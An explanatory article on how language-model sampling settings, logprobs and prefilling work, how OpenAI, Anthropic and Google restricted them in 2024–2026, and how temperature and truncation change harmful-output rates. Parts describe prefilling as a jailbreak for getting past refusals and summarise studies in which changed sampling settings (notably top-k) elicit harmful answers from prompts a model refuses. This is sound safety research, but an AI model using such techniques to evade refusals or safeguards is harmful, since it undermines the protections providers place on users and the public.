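# Provider control over sampling settings, prefilling and log-probabilities as a safety measure for language models

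## How a model's next word is chosen and which settings an API can expose

Provider control over sampling settings is the practice of limiting how far customers may steer a language model's word-by-word output. The provider is the company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it. Customers' programs send requests to the model through an interface called an API. Many customers are deployers, who build a product or an autonomous agent on the model. A request contains the text the model should respond to, and may also contain settings, such as how much randomness to allow, which words to favour, how the answer must begin, or whether to return the probabilities behind each word. By allowing or blocking such a setting, a provider can change how often the model produces harmful output and whether many copies of the model produce it together.

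### From scores to a word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary holds somewhere between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand of them. At each position the model takes in all the text so far and computes one number, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a likelier token. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything, so the serving software turns them into probabilities with a function called softmax. It exponentiates every logit, which makes all the values positive, and divides each by the total, which makes them sum to one. The temperature T enters as a divisor:

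p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

For example, an agent that tidies a company's shared drive might be about to name its next action for a folder of old invoices. If only three tokens are possible, with logits of 2 for "keep", 1 for "move" and 0 for "delete", their exponentials at a temperature of 1 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. These total 11.11, so "keep" has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%.

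| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| move | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| delete | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

The ranking is the same in every column. Temperature only moves probability between the top and bottom of the list, but the effect is large at the bottom, where "delete" is nearly twelve times as likely at T = 2 as at T = 0.5.

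The software must then use these probabilities to choose a token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length one, cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. In place of the dart, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. At T = 1, a number below 0.665 gives "keep", one between 0.665 and 0.910 gives "move", and anything higher gives "delete". The chosen token joins the text, and the whole calculation repeats for the next position. The model cannot remove a token once it has been chosen, so an unlucky draw becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

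### Settings that shape the draw

The customer sets the temperature by sending a number and receives ordinary text, which varies more or less between requests depending on that number. *Create chat completion*, a reference page for OpenAI's API, lists a permitted range of 0 to 2, though not every model accepts the setting.

As the temperature falls towards zero, all the probability shifts to the top token. Division by zero is undefined, so serving programs treat T = 0 as a separate instruction to always take the most probable token. This is called greedy decoding, and in the example it gives "keep" every time. It does not guarantee the most probable text as a whole. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, points out that a good continuation may begin with a less probable word, in which case greedy decoding will miss it. Greedy decoding also tends to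 produce repetitive prose.

Truncation deals with the opposite problem, the long tail of tens of thousands of improbable tokens. Aboulalaâ calculates that if the tail holds 3% of the probability at every step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one token from it. With top-k, the customer sends a whole number k, and the software keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws from those. A fixed k works poorly when the model's certainty varies from word to word. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) therefore introduced top-p, or nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At a top-p of 0.5, the model can produce either of the first two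 but not the third.

Software usually applies the temperature before truncation, so the temperature affects which words are cut. With a top-p of 0.9, "delete" in the table above is cut at T = 1, because "keep" and "move" already cover 91% of the probability. At T = 2 they cover only 81%, so "delete" stays. A provider that fixes only one of these settings therefore still lets users change which words can be chosen.

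A seed is a starting number for the random-number generator. A customer who sends the same seed with the same request should get the same text back, but OpenAI and Google Cloud promise only a best effort to make this happen, and OpenAI now marks the option as deprecated.

The reason for the weak promise also applies to greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers can change the last digits. A busy server processes many requests as one batch, and the order depends on the batch. When the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities, the rounding can determine which one is chosen, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, and the text that follows is then different.

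Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested greedy decoding on Qwen3-8B, a model that anyone can download. One fixed prompt gave the same text in four batch arrangements, but in another arrangement the text differed from the 58th token on. Repeated runs did not reproduce that pattern, so the test proves only that such a difference can occur. Changing the software had a much larger effect. When Verma replaced the library that handles the model's attention calculations, the text changed on 39 to 55% of prompts across three model families, compared with under 1% when Qwen3-8B ran again on the same library. Yet in a Qwen3-8B comparison where 55% of the texts differed, accuracy on the 256 mathematics problems was 90.2% with one library and 92.6% with the other. Two copies of a model can word their answers differently and still mostly do the same thing, so different wording alone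 does not show that randomness keeps copies from failing together.

### Probabilities, biases and first words

An API can also return log-probabilities alongside the text if the customer asks for them. A log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave a token. OpenAI's API can include up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. At T = 1, the three tokens in the example have logprobs of −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. These differ by exactly the same amounts as the logits, because a logprob is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token. A customer who sees logprobs therefore sees the model's internal scores, up to that constant.

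Logit bias lets the customer change the scores. The request lists tokens with a number for each, from −100 to 100 in OpenAI's API, and the software adds these numbers to the logits before drawing the next token. The reply is ordinary text. A bias of 2 on "delete" would raise its probability to 42%, equal to that of "keep". Values near −100 effectively ban a token, and values near 100 effectively force the model to use it.

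With prefilling, the customer writes the start of the model's answer and the API returns the rest. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant, where the customer supplies "The answer is (" and the model returns the single letter C. The model computes its next logits from all the text so far, as usual, and the supplied words count as words it has already written. According to Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the API returns an error if the model does not support prefilling.

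### What reasoning models add

A reasoning model writes a chain of thinking tokens before its answer. OpenAI says this chain can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem, and advises customers who are starting out to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of thinking and answer combined. Its API bills for the thinking tokens but does not show them. When Verma limited Qwen3-8B to 256 tokens in thinking mode, the thinking used all of them and the average answer length was zero.

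Reasoning models have an additional setting for reasoning effort. In OpenAI's API, the customer chooses a level from "none" to "max", though many models accept only part of that scale. The API returns the answer with a count of the thinking tokens used. Anthropic's equivalent either leaves the amount of thinking to the model or, on models that allow it, takes a token budget of at least 1,024.

The software draws thinking tokens in the same way as any others, so temperature and truncation affect the thinking too. Some serving software has a separate temperature setting for thinking. Modular's *SamplingParams*, for example, lists a "thinking temperature" next to the ordinary one. Longer thinking gives sampling more chances to depart from the top token. If the top token has a 99% chance at every step, a sampled chain of 1,000 tokens will follow the top choice throughout only about four times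 in 100,000. Two copies of a reasoning model that receive the same request at T = 1 will almost never think in the same words. Whether they reach different decisions can only be determined by measurement.

### Who runs the sampling code

Ordinary software handles every step after the model computes the logits, and whoever runs that software decides which settings are used. For a hosted model, which customers can reach only through a provider's API, that is the provider. The provider's server can therefore apply, ignore or reject a temperature that a customer includes in a request.

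An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. Its user also runs the sampling code, often with a free program such as vLLM. vLLM accepts all the sampling settings above, lets users add their own functions to rewrite the logits, and can return logprobs for the entire vocabulary, whereas OpenAI returns at most 20 alternatives. The developer can recommend a temperature but cannot enforce it, so restrictions on settings can protect only hosted models.

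### How often, and how many at once

One measure of what a restriction achieves is the harmful-output rate, the share of sampled outputs that a stated test judges harmful for stated inputs and settings. The rate means little without its inputs, settings and test. For example, lowering the temperature makes a rare harmful output rarer but a likely one more likely. If "delete" is the harmful act in the table, the rate falls from 18.6% at T = 2 to 1.6% at T = 0.5. If "delete" had the top logit instead, the rate would rise from 50.6% to 86.7% over the same change in temperature.

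Measuring the rate also takes many samples. OpenAI's API can return up to 128 answers to one request, but a harm that occurs once in a thousand answers has only a 12% chance of appearing among them.

Correlation between copies is how much more likely one copy of a model is to act harmfully when another copy given the same input has done so. Suppose a hotel has a hundred guests, each with an alarm clock that fails one night in a hundred. If each clock runs on its own battery, about one guest oversleeps on a typical morning. If the clocks fail only when their shared mains supply does, everyone wakes on time on 99 mornings out of 100 and all hundred guests oversleep on the other. The average is one late guest per morning in both cases.

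Insurers already price this difference. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not an upstream failure that causes a thousand losses at once. He also co-wrote a report warning that a severe AI event could cause around $100 billion in direct losses, which Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes as a scenario, not a forecast. These are one broker's judgements about what insurers can bear, and they do not show how likely such an event is.

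A small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one of them can spread to every application that relies on it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Having three agents check each other's work offers less protection than it appears to if they are built on the same model, because they can all fail on the same input and their agreement then looks like confirmation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this danger monoculture collapse.

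A deployer with a single agent has reason to care mostly about its failure rate, but a provider whose model runs all the agents must also care about how correlated their failures are. Tests that examine one model's answers one at a time will not reveal this correlation, and sampling settings do not fully control it. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other than two weaker models from the same company. If that holds outside the simulation, no single provider can remove all the risk of simultaneous failure through its own API settings.

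## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now let customers control, and the reasons given

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stopped customers from changing the temperature or writing the start of the answer (prefilling) on most of their leading models. They made these changes between 2024 and 2026, in different orders and with different exceptions. None of their documentation gives safety as the reason for fixing the temperature. An OpenAI employee made a safety argument against prefilling in a public forum comment, but no provider's documentation includes one.

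### The record by date

OpenAI was the first of the three to restrict these settings. Its first reasoning models, the o1 series of 2024, ran at a fixed temperature and top-p of 1 and returned no logprobs. Later models in its GPT-5 series accept a temperature, a top-p and a request for logprobs when reasoning effort is set to "none", the level at which the model answers without writing thinking tokens first. At every other level, customers must remove all three from their requests. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* repeats this rule for the current family of models.

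A customer's control therefore depends on whether the chosen model offers "none". According to an earlier version of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-5.6 offered it, including on the flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol also offers it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so a customer who upgrades from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol loses temperature, top-p and logprobs. OpenAI advises such customers to use "low" instead. However, the newer and cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra kept "none". The guide does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra.

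Anthropic restricted its settings in smaller steps, dated in its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). In May 2025 it lowered the default top-p for all models from 0.999 to 0.99. From Opus 4.1, in August 2025, customers could set temperature or top-p but not both, and the same rule applied to Sonnet 4.5 that September. Anthropic ended prefilling with Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, though that model still accepted a temperature. Since Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, the API has returned an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic extended both restrictions to its small, fast models with Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. They also apply to Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to leave out the sampling settings and warns that prefilling returns an error.

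Google stopped supporting prefilling and sampling settings in July 2026, with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A request that ends with a prefilled response now fails. A request that sets a temperature succeeds, but the API ignores the value. Google applies these rules to all later Gemini models, and has said that future generations will return an error for sampling settings instead of ignoring them. Gemini 4 belongs to a later generation, but Google's guide was written before its release, so it doesn't show whether Gemini 4 returns that error.

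| Provider | Model | Temperature, top-p, top-k | Logprobs | Prefilling | If a customer sends a blocked setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Temperature and top-p, at effort "none" only | At "none" only | No | Unsupported; OpenAI tells customers to remove it |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No | No | Unsupported; OpenAI tells customers to remove it |
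| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | Yes, but not temperature and top-p together | No | Yes | Error for the pair; logprobs request ignored |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | Yes, but not temperature and top-p together | No | No | Error; logprobs request ignored |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and later, including Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Default values only | No | No | Error; logprobs request ignored |
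| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (July 2026) | No | Not among the announced changes | No | Sampling settings ignored; error for prefilling |
| Google | Later generations | No | Not among the announced changes | No | Error announced for both |

Anthropic applied its 2026 restrictions only to new models. Haiku 4.5 still accepts a prefilled answer, as did Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic scheduled for retirement on 30 November 2026. Customers can keep the old controls by staying on an older model, but only until the provider withdraws it.

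The logprobs column is less certain than the others. Anthropic runs a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's API talk to Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this layer ignores requests for logprobs, a logit bias or a seed, and always returns an empty logprobs field. For Gemini, the evidence is a forum thread, *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, in which Jiri_Podivin asked which features Google's equivalent layer offered and learned that it did not yet include logprobs. That answer dates from 2025 or earlier and covers only the compatibility layer, so it does not show what Google's own interface returns today.

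### What the fixed values are

The providers have fixed their models' sampling settings at values that leave plenty of randomness, so the output is not deterministic. On Claude 4.7 and later, Anthropic allows only a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.99. AWS, which also sells access to Claude, lists the same values in *Claude Fable 5.1* and adds that the model does not support top-k. Google's published defaults for Gemini are a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64.

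These values would not have protected the company whose agent was choosing what to do with a folder of old invoices. At T = 1, "keep" and "move" have a combined probability of 0.91, which is below both 0.95 and 0.99, so "delete" can still be sampled after truncation under either provider's defaults.

Claude's temperature range also ran only from 0 to 1, while OpenAI's runs to 2. Anthropic's rule therefore removed only the lower temperatures, which a cautious deployer might have wanted because the probability of "delete" falls to 1.6% at T = 0.5. The rule cannot be justified as a way to stop Claude customers from flattening the probabilities until strange outputs appear, because they could not do that before. That argument does apply to OpenAI, and to Gemini, which used to accept temperatures up to 2.

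How a request with unsupported settings is handled also depends on the customer's route to the model. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that it silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Sonnet 5, whereas Anthropic's own API returns an error. A researcher who requests a temperature of 0 through OpenRouter will therefore receive text drawn at the default temperature, without any warning. The same can happen with Gemini 3.6 Flash on Google's own API. Any published measurement that reports a temperature for one of these models should be checked, since the server may not have used the temperature requested.

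### Reasons for fixing the sampling settings

Google has come closest to a technical explanation. In its guide to Gemini 3, an earlier release than Gemini 3.6 Flash, it recommended leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warned that lower values could make the model loop or do worse on difficult reasoning. This is plausible because greedy decoding tends to produce repetition, and a long chain of thinking gives it more opportunity to occur. But the warning is about quality and covers only temperatures below 1, so it gives no reason to block a higher value such as 1.2. When Google later withdrew the settings altogether, it told customers how to change their code but gave no further explanation.

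In its guide for customers moving to Opus 5, Anthropic recommends prompting to guide the model's behaviour and notes that a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. Prompting is a substitute for the setting, and the note about temperature 0 answers a complaint that customers were likely to make, but neither explains why Anthropic removed the setting. The closest thing to a reason in Anthropic's record is older and again concerns quality: in May 2025, Anthropic lowered the default top-p to improve answers and reduce errors in the model's use of tools.

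OpenAI simply lists the settings as unsupported when the model reasons.

Any other reasons have to be inferred, though the rules offer some clues. OpenAI's restriction depends on whether the model is thinking. GPT-6 Luna, for example, accepts a temperature setting at effort "none" but not at "low". If OpenAI regarded an adjustable temperature as dangerous in itself, it would have little reason to allow it whenever thinking is off. A concern about the quality of long reasoning would fit this pattern better, as would a wish to keep customers from probing the thinking.

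Neither motive explains Anthropic's restriction as well. Opus 4.7 rejects a temperature setting even when thinking is off, which is its default, and so does Opus 5 when the customer turns thinking off. Anthropic must have had a reason that also applies to answers produced without thinking.

Watermarking may be one reason Anthropic fixed Opus 4.7's sampling settings. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, which lets software recognise the text later. The pattern usually requires some freedom in choosing each word, which a low temperature takes away. On 3 November 2026 Anthropic announced that text from Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 carries its watermark, but that Sonnet 4.6's text might not carry it if the customer changes a sampling setting. Customers cannot change Opus 4.7's settings, so it needs no such exception. The fixed settings clearly help the watermark,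 but it is unknown whether Anthropic had this in mind when it fixed them more than six months before the announcement.

A provider might also fix the temperature to make its safety tests more relevant. When customers can adjust the temperature, a harmful-output rate measured at T = 1 is a poor guide to the rate for a deployer who has chosen 0.2. With a fixed temperature, the provider can test at the setting every customer uses. I think this is a real benefit, whatever value the provider picks, but none of the three companies claims it.

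For logprobs, the usual suspicion is that providers want to make their models harder to copy. OpenAI's guide gives no reason for withholding them.

### The argument over prefilling

Prefilling is the only control that employees of two providers have publicly disagreed about. While Anthropic still allowed it, Ted Sanders of OpenAI suggested in a forum comment that Anthropic turn it off. He called prefilling a known way to jailbreak models, or get them to produce what they were trained to refuse, and thought no model resisted it perfectly. He wrote that OpenAI disables it "for safety", even though customers like the extra control.

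His argument was partly about competition. A provider that closes the option can lose customers who value it, but if all the major providers close it, none loses business to the others. Sanders thought such a common standard was achievable, but that the longer some companies held out, the more likely it was that everyone would give up. He was also open to the objection that prefilling adds little harm beyond what other jailbreaks already make possible.

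Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied to Sanders that the company allowed prefilling partly because it thought its Constitutional Classifiers were robust to it. These are separate models that screen a conversation and block dangerous content. Prefilling makes the model that writes the answer less likely to begin with a refusal, but a separate classifier can still judge the finished text.

The two positions are compatible, because Sanders was describing how well a model refuses by itself and Hubinger was describing the whole system around it. A classifier blocks only the subjects its makers trained it to recognise, such as help with biological weapons. For other harms, the model's own refusals remain the main defence, so Sanders's point still applies. Hubinger's reply was brief and included no test results, so it is evidence of what Anthropic believed but not of how well the classifiers performed.

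Anthropic later did what Sanders had asked. Its release note for Opus 4.6 states that the model does not support prefilling, but gives no reason. With Google's change in July 2026, all three providers had reached the common standard he had hoped for. They may have had reasons other than his argument. When a customer supplies the start of the answer, a reasoning model has no natural place for its thinking. This would be reason enough to drop prefilling from models that always think, though thinking was still optional on Opus 4.6.

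One hint that Anthropic knew about the safety problem comes from its *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, which sorts customers' uses of prefilling by purpose and suggests a replacement for each. One purpose is avoiding "unwanted refusals", so some customers were using prefilled words to get past refusals. Many of them presumably had legitimate requests that the model had turned down by mistake, but the technique does not depend on the request being legitimate.

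### What developers object to

Many of the complaints are about software that suddenly stopped working. Cursor, an AI coding program, failed with Opus 4.7 on Amazon's cloud because it was still sending a temperature setting. Cursor acknowledged that the bug was its own in the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer complained of more pitfalls than the announcement had implied. That complaint is fair, because Anthropic's release note for Opus 4.7 mentioned "API breaking changes" without naming one, and customers had to open a separate guide to learn that their temperature setting would now make every request fail.

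People who had never heard of prefilling ran into trouble too. In June 2026 a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reported in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* that requests to the model failed 70% or more of the time because the conversation did not end with a user's message. The user could not tell whether Anthropic had changed its API or Google had changed its tool, and had no setting to correct in either case. A change in the tool is more likely, because Anthropic's rule against such requests was already four months old.

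Google ignores the sampling settings for now instead of returning an error. This avoids breaking software, but a program's behaviour can change without the developer noticing, which an error message would help prevent. A deployer who had set the temperature to 0.2 to keep an agent steady would get no warning after moving to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the agent's behaviour would become more varied.

Anthropic's answer about lost determinism is accurate but addresses only part of the objection. Temperature 0 could still produce nearly identical text, as it did in Verma's repeat runs on unchanged software, though results from a provider's busy servers would probably be less consistent. At a temperature of 1, two answers of any substantial length will usually differ, which developers will notice when they hunt for a bug or compare two versions of a prompt.

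The loss of variety matters less to Claude customers, who could never set the temperature above 1, than to Gemini customers, who could. Google advises customers who want more consistent output, but not those who used a high temperature to collect many different ideas. Those seeking variety can ask for it in the prompt or send the request repeatedly. Google has also removed the option to receive several candidate answers from one request, and Anthropic's compatibility layer allows only one.

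### The official replacements

Google and Anthropic both point customers to written instructions for consistency. Google suggests a system instruction, which is text that applies to the whole conversation, with explicit rules for the task. Unlike temperature, an instruction changes the logits the model produces, but tokens are still drawn at random.

An instruction's effect on consistency depends on how certain it makes the model. With top-p at 0.99, the software discards every token but the top one whenever that token has a probability of at least 99%, so the model behaves as it would under greedy decoding at those positions. An instruction such as "never delete a file" might push "keep" past that threshold, and the agent would then choose it every time. If the instruction raised "keep" only from 66.5% to 95%, some randomness would remain under Anthropic's setting, while a top-p of 0.95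 would remove it. Written rules can restore consistency on clear-cut choices, but they work poorly where several continuations are reasonable, as in most prose.

Prefilling had several uses, and each has its own replacement. Customers who supplied an opening bracket to force a machine-readable format can use structured outputs instead. They describe the required format, and the server prevents the model from producing anything that does not fit it. This replaces the most common harmless use of prefilling without letting customers write any of the model's words. Structured outputs left their trial phase on 29 January 2026, a week before Anthropic ended prefilling with Opus 4.6, which suggests that Anthropic planned them as a replacement.

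Anthropic advises customers who want to avoid a chatty introduction to ask for a direct answer in the system prompt. If an answer breaks off halfway, it advises them to quote the unfinished text in a new message and ask the model to continue. Reminders that customers used to put in the model's turn now belong in the user's turn. Anthropic says clear instructions are usually enough to prevent unwanted refusals. In all these cases, the model receives the text as the customer's words and can decline to follow it.

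One of the replacements, structured outputs, is unavailable with Fable 5.2 to organisations that manage their own encryption keys, so Anthropic tells them to check the model's output in their own code. Anthropic has also removed some other ways to steer a response. With Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, customers can no longer switch off thinking or force the model to call a particular tool, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, and the API checks whether they have edited the conversation before a block of thinking. A deployer who needs a tool call must now ask for it in the prompt. Anthropic can guarantee that any call the model makes will have the right form, but the model may answer in plain text instead.

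## How temperature and truncation change the rate of harmful outputs

As the "delete" example showed, a lower temperature can make a harmful output rarer or more common, depending on how likely it was to begin with. The same is true of tighter truncation. In the simplest case, where a model chooses between one harmful token and one safe token, an exact formula gives the effect of temperature.

### The odds of harm

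Let z_h be the logit of the harmful token and z_s that of the safe one. Softmax divides both exponentials by the same total, so the total drops out of the ratio between the two probabilities. This ratio is the odds of harm:

odds at T = exp(z_h / T) / exp(z_s / T) = exp((z_h − z_s) / T)

If the harm has probability p at T = 1, its odds there are p / (1 − p), which must equal exp(z_h − z_s). Dividing an exponent by T is the same as raising the whole expression to the power 1/T, so at any other temperature:

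odds at T = (p / (1 − p))^(1/T)

A harm with a probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. Setting T = 0.5 squares those odds to 1 to 9,801, a probability of about 0.01%. Setting T = 2 takes their square root, which gives odds of roughly 1 to 10, or 9.1%.

| Probability of harm at T = 1 | Greedy decoding | T = 0.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0.01% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 0% | 1.2% | 25% |
| 60% | 100% | 69% | 55% |

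When the model chooses between two outcomes, lowering the temperature makes a harmful outcome less likely if its probability is below 50% and more likely if it is above 50%. At exactly 50%, temperature has no effect because the odds are 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. If the agent on the shared drive has a 1% chance of choosing "delete", greedy decoding removes the danger. If a badly worded instruction has raised that chance to 60%, greedy decoding deletes the folder every time, and other copies with the same input will do the same.

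A deployer rarely knows whether a lower temperature will make a harmful response to a given input more or less likely. The best argument for a low temperature is that most harmful acts by a well-trained model are presumably minority outcomes, which a low temperature makes rarer. Fixing T at 1 gives up that benefit to prevent the increase in harmful outputs at T = 2, a setting that Anthropic never offered.

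### From one token to a whole answer

An answer takes hundreds of draws, and the formula does not apply to the answer as a whole. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that drawing each token at a low temperature is not the same as sharpening the probabilities of complete answers. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that they differ because the software rescales the probabilities to sum to one at every token, by an amount that depends on the text so far.

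The error can reverse the predicted direction of the effect. If an agent makes 100 decisions in a row, each with a 1% chance of harm at T = 1, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the risk at each decision to 0.01% and the rate for the whole run to 1%. Applying the odds formula directly to the 63% would wrongly predict a rise to 75%.

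Refusals are closer to the two-token case, because the opening words largely determine whether the model refuses. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, looked at the 91 harmful requests in one test set that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding. In 87 cases the refusal began with the same few words. When the model answered refused prompts at T = 2, 43% of samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening, while the rest refused in different words. The formula cannot predict how many of these departures end in harmful output, so harmful-output rates have to be measured on complete answers.

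### What truncation removes

Truncation can reduce the probability of a rare harm to exactly zero, which no temperature above zero can do. Suppose the three most likely tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6% and 2%, and the third would begin a harmful action. With a top-p of 0.95, the software keeps only the first two, because they total 96%, and rescales them to 93.75% and 6.25%. The third token then cannot appear at that position, however often the customer repeats the request. With a top-p of 0.99 it can, because the first two total less than 99%.

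When truncation removes a harmful token, it does so at a single position, and the model may still take the same action through another word or later in the answer. Truncation can also remove the safe option. If the harmful token had a probability of 96% and a refusal token 3%, a top-p of 0.95 would leave only the harmful token.

When a customer doesn't set top-p, a default applies, so the choice of default is relevant to safety. Google's published default of 0.95 would remove the 2% token, while Anthropic's 0.99 would keep it. Open-weight models also come with different defaults. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ran each model at its suggested settings, with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8 for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, and 1.1 and 0.95 for Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct. This is a sensible way to test models as people will use them, but a gap between two models' safety scores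 may come partly from their settings.

Other testers try to hold the temperature constant, but some APIs don't let them set it. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) used T = 0 where the API allowed it and otherwise accepted the provider's defaults, which it describes as deterministic or low in randomness. That description would be wrong for the Claude models that Anthropic has fixed at a temperature of 1.

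The largest reported effect of truncation is in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025). Lin, Suri and colleagues built software that searches a model's possible answers for a harmful one, with another language model as judge. The search had ten minutes for each of 128 harmful prompts. Under Llama 3.1 8B's default settings (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9), it succeeded on 24% of the prompts. With top-k sampling it succeeded on more than 90%, whether k was 5, 10 or 20. When the model is almost certain to refuse, top-p may leave only the refusal, but a top-k of 5 always keeps four alternatives, however improbable.

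The search looked for improbable answers, so these percentages are not rates of harmful output. It accepted any answer at least one ten-thousandth as probable as a typical answer of the same length. Lin and colleagues take this threshold to represent a harm that might appear once in 10,000 generations, but any particular answer of that length is already improbable, so its true frequency could be far lower. Ordinary sampling with the same token budget found harmful answers to only 11.7% of the prompts under default settings. The search also ran out of time on 70% of prompts, so its figure of 24% understates what the default settings allow.

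The study makes a more convincing case that a test at one setting reveals little about others. On 30 of the 128 prompts, the search found no harmful answer under Llama's default settings but found one once the settings changed. Lin and colleagues suspect that safety training ends up fitted to the default settings, as an earlier study of open models had proposed. If so, a provider that fixes the settings also keeps customers within the range where the training works best. Better training can also close most of the gap between settings. For a model with a defence called latent adversarial training, the search found no harmful answers at the default settings and found them for only 2.3% of prompts with a top-k of 5.

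### Measured effects of temperature

Temperature has a less consistent effect than the top-k result might suggest. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1, without top-p or top-k. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. On average across the models, the five labels differed on 7.8% of requests at T = 0 and 19.4% at T = 1. Yet full compliance was least common at T = 1, at 3.0%.

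Labels can change more often at a higher temperature without harmful outputs becoming more common. A higher temperature raises the compliance rate on requests that a model usually refuses and lowers it on requests that it usually answers. Labels become less stable in both cases, but the average compliance rate can rise or fall. Larsen suggests a different explanation, that answers at T = 1 are less coherent and so engage less with the request. The data do not distinguish between the two explanations.

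The labels varied most where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear. Fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed for 89% of the requests about copyrighted material, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Some of the variation came from the judge, Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1. It gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5 7B had written exactly the same answer five times.

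Howard and colleagues tested higher temperatures, which OpenAI still allows on some models. They gave 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful, to seven open-weight models and had three judge models vote on each response. When a model had refused a prompt under greedy decoding, 91.9% of its samples at T = 2 were also refusals, on average. However, the share of refused prompts that received at least one coherent answer in ten tries rose from 17% at T = 1 to 38% at T = 2 for Gemma-4-E4B, and from 3% to 16% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, so not all of these answers were harmful.

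This comparison began with prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, so it could only show that higher temperatures weaken refusals. It excluded prompts that drew a harmful greedy answer, where a higher temperature might have helped. Howard and colleagues did check prompts that drew a harmless greedy answer, and found that only 0.7 to 1.4% of samples at T = 2 were harmful.

High temperatures also make text incoherent, which limits the harm it can do. With Llama 3.1 8B's default top-p of 0.9, 70.5% of the text was incoherent at T = 1.5 and almost all of it was at T = 2. Howard and colleagues therefore gave that model a truncation method that adapts to its certainty at each token. This kept the answers readable, including the harmful ones. Because such truncation makes high temperatures more useful to all users, including malicious ones, a provider needs to know both settings to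 judge the risk of either.

Two smaller comparisons suggest that higher temperatures increase harmful outputs, though not for every model. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested reasoning models after extra safety training. Attacks succeeded more often as temperature, top-p or top-k rose. Temperature had the largest effect, and on one set of prompts the success rate rose sharply once temperature exceeded 0.8. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Models based on Llama always produced more harmful answers at 0.7, but temperature had no discernible effect on those based on Mistral.

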